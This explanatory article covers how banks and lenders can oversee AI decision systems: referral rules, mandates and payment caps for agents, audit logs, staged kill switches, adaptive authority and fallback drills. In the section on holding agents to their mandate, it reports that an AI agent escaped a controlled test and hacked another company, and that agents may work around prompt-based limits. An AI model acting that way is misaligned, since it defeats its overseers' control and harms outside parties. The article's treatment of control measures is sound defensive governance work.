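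When the queue is long, sending another case for review also delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues include this delay in k, so their system refers a case only when the expected loss from an error exceeds k. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, with a simulated queue and experts who were always right. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but it made a large difference once a backlog formed. If a lender used this method, two identical applicants could be treated differently because one applied on a quiet day and the other on a busy one. A bank could reasonably accept that for a minor check, but not for a review it has promised to everyone in a certain position.

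The referral rule can also change how well people review. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that standard methods refer too many cases of whichever kind is rare in the training data. In a set of chest X-rays, the methods referred about a tenth of all the images but between 38 and 48 per cent of those in the rarer class. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix, possibly because they doubted that the same answer could be right so often. Classifying galaxies is very different from underwriting, but the result suggests that c and n depend partly on which cases staff are sent, so a lender that changes its referral rule should measure them again.

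Choosing the better of a person's answer and a model's answer can still leave errors when each is based on only part of the relevant information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an example in which the model has one of two facts, the person has the other, and combining them would avoid the errors. At the lender, the model's data may show that an applicant missed payments last year, while the underwriter learns that she has since found a permanent job.

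Two other designs change what the decision-maker knows. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose system chooses between two fraud models and also selects what information to obtain first, such as the account's recent transactions or a report on the customer's device. The other design leaves the decision with a person but controls when that person sees the system's score. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reports that Noti and Chen tested this in a large experiment on pretrial risk. Participants made their own estimate, and the system showed its score only when the score was predicted to be more accurate than theirs. Participants made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

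### Holding an agent to its mandate

AI agents that can move money need limits that they can't change. An instruction in a prompt is a weak limit, because the agent may misread it or find a way around it. CNA reports that policymakers became more worried about agents evading their limits after an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank can put the limits in its payment software instead of in a prompt, so that the software blocks any payment outside them.

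*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes that the bank write a mandate naming the agent, the acts it may perform, the people those acts may affect, the spending limits and the expiry date. The mandate also specifies the policy, model, tools and prompts that apply, so the agent doesn't keep its authority automatically when someone changes one of them.

In the main example, an agent may release payments of up to 50 units without approval, within a total cap of 100, of which it has already used 20. It proposes a payment of 60, which fits under the cap but needs a person's approval. That approval covers only this request, for this amount, under the current mandate and settings, so it doesn't permit the agent to make similar payments. If important new evidence arrives, the approval lapses and the person must review the request again.

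The bank's software then repeats its checks at the moment the bank becomes bound to make the payment. It confirms that the mandate is still in force, the evidence is still valid and the payment still fits under the cap. It makes these checks, reserves the money and writes the record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two payments of 40 could each pass a check against an unused cap of 70 and together exceed it by 10.

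Kurz and colleagues also state that monitoring counts as control only if there is time to detect a problem, notify someone, assess it and stop the payment before it is committed. Suppose an alert takes 20 seconds to appear and 10 to reach an analyst, who needs three minutes to understand it and five seconds to act, for a total of 215 seconds. She can control a payment that the bank holds for five minutes, but not one that takes ten seconds, even if she is nominally on the loop.

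The researchers tested the design on cases they constructed, not on live payments. Their rules required the bank to withhold a payment in 123 of 144 sequences of events. Software that relied on the earlier assessment released 23 of those payments, while software that checked the current state released none. This shows the danger of relying on old information, but the researchers' own specification determined which decisions counted as correct. The tests can't show whether a bank would write sensible mandates or whether its staff could handle the resulting holds. In a survey about the design, 15 people gave it a median usefulness score of 90 out of 100, and all 15 wanted parts of it explained more fully.

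Withholding every doubtful payment protects the bank but can leave a customer unable to pay her rent. Under the proposal, each hold has a responsible employee, a deputy and deadlines for reviewing the case and updating the customer. If a deadline passes, the case moves to someone more senior, but the payment isn't released automatically. By contrast, Michigan's MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as grounds for a finding of fraud.

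### Records that show who settled the case

An investigator can't tell from a log of only the amount, time and outcome whether an agent followed the policy its managers approved. In an example from Kurz and colleagues, a bank authorises an agent to put customers' time first, but someone transmits the rule incorrectly, and the agent perfectly follows a rule that puts the bank's effort first. To find the mistake, the investigator needs the rule managers approved, the rule the agent applied and the information the agent had when it chose.

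For cases with a reviewer, the log should also show the suggested outcome, which documents she opened, how long she spent and whether she changed anything. These records may matter legally as well as for audits. In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on meaningful human involvement. According to EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's draft by a British firm that assesses AI governance, under the guidance a person should review every decision before it takes effect and the institution should document her involvement. Occasional spot checks wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. A lender that relies on spot checks could still automate its decisions, but would have to offer applicants the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

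An underwriter can open a document without reading it, and employees who know what the log measures may click through every page. Logs are therefore better evidence that a review wasn't genuine than that it was.

### Stopping a system and undoing its acts

If an agent has paid 300 wrong refunds, switching it off doesn't recover the money. That requires new transactions, and Kurz and colleagues argue that each of these needs its own authority and must leave the original record intact. If the bank doesn't know whether a payment went through, it should find out before trying again, to avoid paying twice.

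EthicAI recommends carrying out irreversible actions in stages. A bank with 1,000 refunds to pay could release ten, check them and then release the rest. The FSB's June draft also mentions requiring two people to authorise transactions above a set value, or having a person execute the payment so that the AI agent has no direct access to the payment system.

Switching a system off completely can also do harm, especially if customers depend on it. The FSB's draft therefore includes a form of kill switch that moves a system from autonomous to human operation in steps. The lender could lower its automatic loan limit from £2,000 to £500, then require human approval for every loan, and finally stop the model. Managers are more likely to use a control that doesn't shut down the whole business.

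### Adjusting authority as evidence changes

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a way to adjust a system's authority continuously. The institution keeps a reference process that it has validated independently, such as an older model or a committee's method, and blends its recommendation with the AI's:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

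The weight α is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If α is 0.25, and the AI recommends putting 60 per cent of a fund in shares while the reference process recommends 40 per cent, the fund puts 45 per cent in shares.

Dixon chooses α by weighing the expected return against several penalties. One penalty uses Belief-at-Risk, which rises when the institution is unsure about current conditions, when its beliefs have changed abruptly or when being wrong would be costly. Another grows with the distance from the reference recommendation. The AI's stated confidence is recorded separately and doesn't count as proof of reliability.

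A simplified version shows how authority falls as risk rises. Let G be the expected gain from following the AI instead of the reference process, R the Belief-at-Risk penalty at full authority and D the penalty for moving all the way to the AI's recommendation. Ignoring the other costs and any effect on later decisions, the best weight is

α = (G − R) / 2D,

kept between 0 and 1. If G is 6, R is 4 and D is 4, α is 0.25. If uncertainty raises R to 6, α falls to zero and the institution returns to the reference process.

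Dixon compared his full policy with five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. In the simulations, his policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a policy that quickly moved back towards the reference process did best when the AI was persistently poor. The score was the objective that Dixon's policy is designed to maximise, which gives his policy an advantage. No organisation used the policy to make real decisions.

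Blending works for investments but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an insurer approves an operation. For those, an institution could instead vary the share of cases the system may settle or the largest amount it may approve. It would also have to avoid changing these limits so often that similar customers were treated differently from week to week.

### What an override rate means

The override rate is the easiest measure of human review to collect and one of the easiest to misread. Suppose two lenders each refer 1,500 applications a month, and the reviewers at each make 15 overrides, all of them correct:

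| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 150 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 15 | 15 |
| Errors left | 5 | 135 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

A low override rate can occur when an accurate system has attentive reviewers or when a poor system has passive ones. A high rate is ambiguous too, since reviewers may be correcting a bad system or rejecting good advice, as the loan specialists in earlier experiments did. Setting a target would make matters worse, because underwriters who were short of it would find decisions to override.

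Seeding errors in the queues, as in airport screening, can reveal the difference between the two lenders. Suppose each lender adds 40 errors, and Lender A's reviewers catch 30 while Lender B's catch four. Their catch rates are then 75 and 10 per cent. Dividing each lender's 15 real corrections by its catch rate gives an estimated 20 wrong suggestions at Lender A and 150 at Lender B. The true number for Lender B could plausibly be from about 65 to 380, but even 65 would be much worse than Lender A's 20.

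Reviewing the 40 invented errors at 17 minutes each takes about 11 hours a month. The test may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Pesenti and colleagues describe research showing that people miss more targets when targets make up no more than a tenth of what they see. Adding 40 errors to Lender A's 20 triples the number in the queue, so its reviewers may be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day. Invented errors could also be easier to spot than real ones. The lender should include invented files with correct suggestions too, so that it can measure how many of these its reviewers wrongly override.

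In a blind second review, another underwriter decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's suggestion or the first underwriter's decision. If the first underwriters agree with the system 99 per cent of the time and the blind reviewers only 85 per cent, the first underwriters are probably following its suggestions. Those suggestions may still be right, because the blind reviewers may be less accurate than the system. Someone has to investigate the disagreements, ideally by finding facts that neither the reviewers nor the system had. The sample should also include cases that the system settled alone, or the lender will learn nothing about most of its decisions.

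Appeals provide evidence from people with a strong reason to look for errors. If 60 of 3,000 declined applicants appeal and 30 win, at least 1 per cent of the declines were wrong. As with the nH Predict appeals, the success rate is weak evidence about the people who didn't appeal. EthicAI recommends logging appeals and looking for patterns, which is probably the best use of appeals. Ten successful appeals from people with the same employer could reveal a faulty data feed that a random sample of 100 files would miss.

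### Widening, narrowing and withdrawing authority

A manager who sees disappointing results will be tempted to find reasons why they don't count, particularly if she has already promised the savings. The FSB's draft recommends setting performance thresholds before seeing the results where possible, and giving the monitoring to people who didn't design the system. An institution could use grounds like these:

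| Change | Reasonable grounds |
|---|---|
| Widen | Checks that include adverse outcomes show few errors, and the new cases resemble those already checked |
| Narrow | Estimates of error no longer match results, more appeals succeed, reviewers fall behind, or a new model, tool or prompt lacks testing |
| Withdraw | The system produces unlawful outcomes, nobody can reconstruct its decisions, or staff can't stop it in time |

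Widening the AI system's authority requires more evidence than managers may expect. If reviewers thoroughly check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the lender can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At 17 minutes per case, that takes 85 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 error-free cases and 850 hours, about two months' work for all three underwriters. For most loans, that much checking isn't worth doing, so the lender should widen the system's authority in small steps and cap the total amount at risk.

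Narrowing a system's authority should need less proof than widening it, but a very sensitive trigger would cause frequent disruption. Suppose a lender accepts an error rate of 2 per cent, checks 100 cases a month and narrows the system's authority if it finds five or more errors. A system with a 2 per cent error rate would set off the trigger about one month in 20. That seems tolerable if narrowing means a lower loan limit while someone investigates, but not if it means closing the product.

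Waiting for customers to default is too slow. If defaults take six months to appear, the lender will approve 33,000 loans before it sees the effect of a fault. Changes in the approval rate, the distribution of scores or the types of applicant appear within days. They are good reasons to check a sample early, though they don't prove that anything is wrong, since a new advertising campaign could have the same effect.

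The FSB's draft allows for temporary restrictions, such as limiting a system to lower-risk work until concerns ease, and says that poor results may mean updating, redeveloping or retiring the system. It also describes a large international bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model didn't consistently beat the existing one, and its training data didn't represent the conditions in which it would be used. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one, which was easy because it was still running.

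### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

Withdrawing an automated system is much harder once an institution has dismissed the people who used to decide. Those who remain may also be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Kurz and colleagues cite, describes this problem. If the hypothetical lender's model stopped, its three underwriters would fall more than 8,500 files behind in the first month, so the accountable manager might not dare to stop it even though she has the formal authority.

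EthicAI recommends naming skill erosion as a separate risk and holding "AI-off" drills for critical work. It also warns that banks that use the same suppliers may lose skills at the same time, leaving few experienced people to hire when a shared system fails. EthicAI sells assurance services and offers no measurements of how quickly skills fade, but its proposal is easy to try.

In a one-day drill, the lender's three underwriters could assess about 74 randomly chosen applications without seeing the model's scores. These should include ordinary applications as well as doubtful ones. If the drill doesn't affect real outcomes, applicants bear no risk, and the lender can use the results as blind second reviews. The lender would learn whether its underwriters can still judge an application from scratch, but it would still have to find the other 17 underwriters it would need.

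The fallback can be another automated system instead of people. A bank couldn't hire enough analysts to check 20 million payments a month, so it might keep an older fraud model or a simple set of limits ready. The lender could do the same for small loans and save its underwriters for cases where a conversation matters. It should test the fallback on current applications, since a model that nobody has run for three years may no longer accept the data the lender collects.
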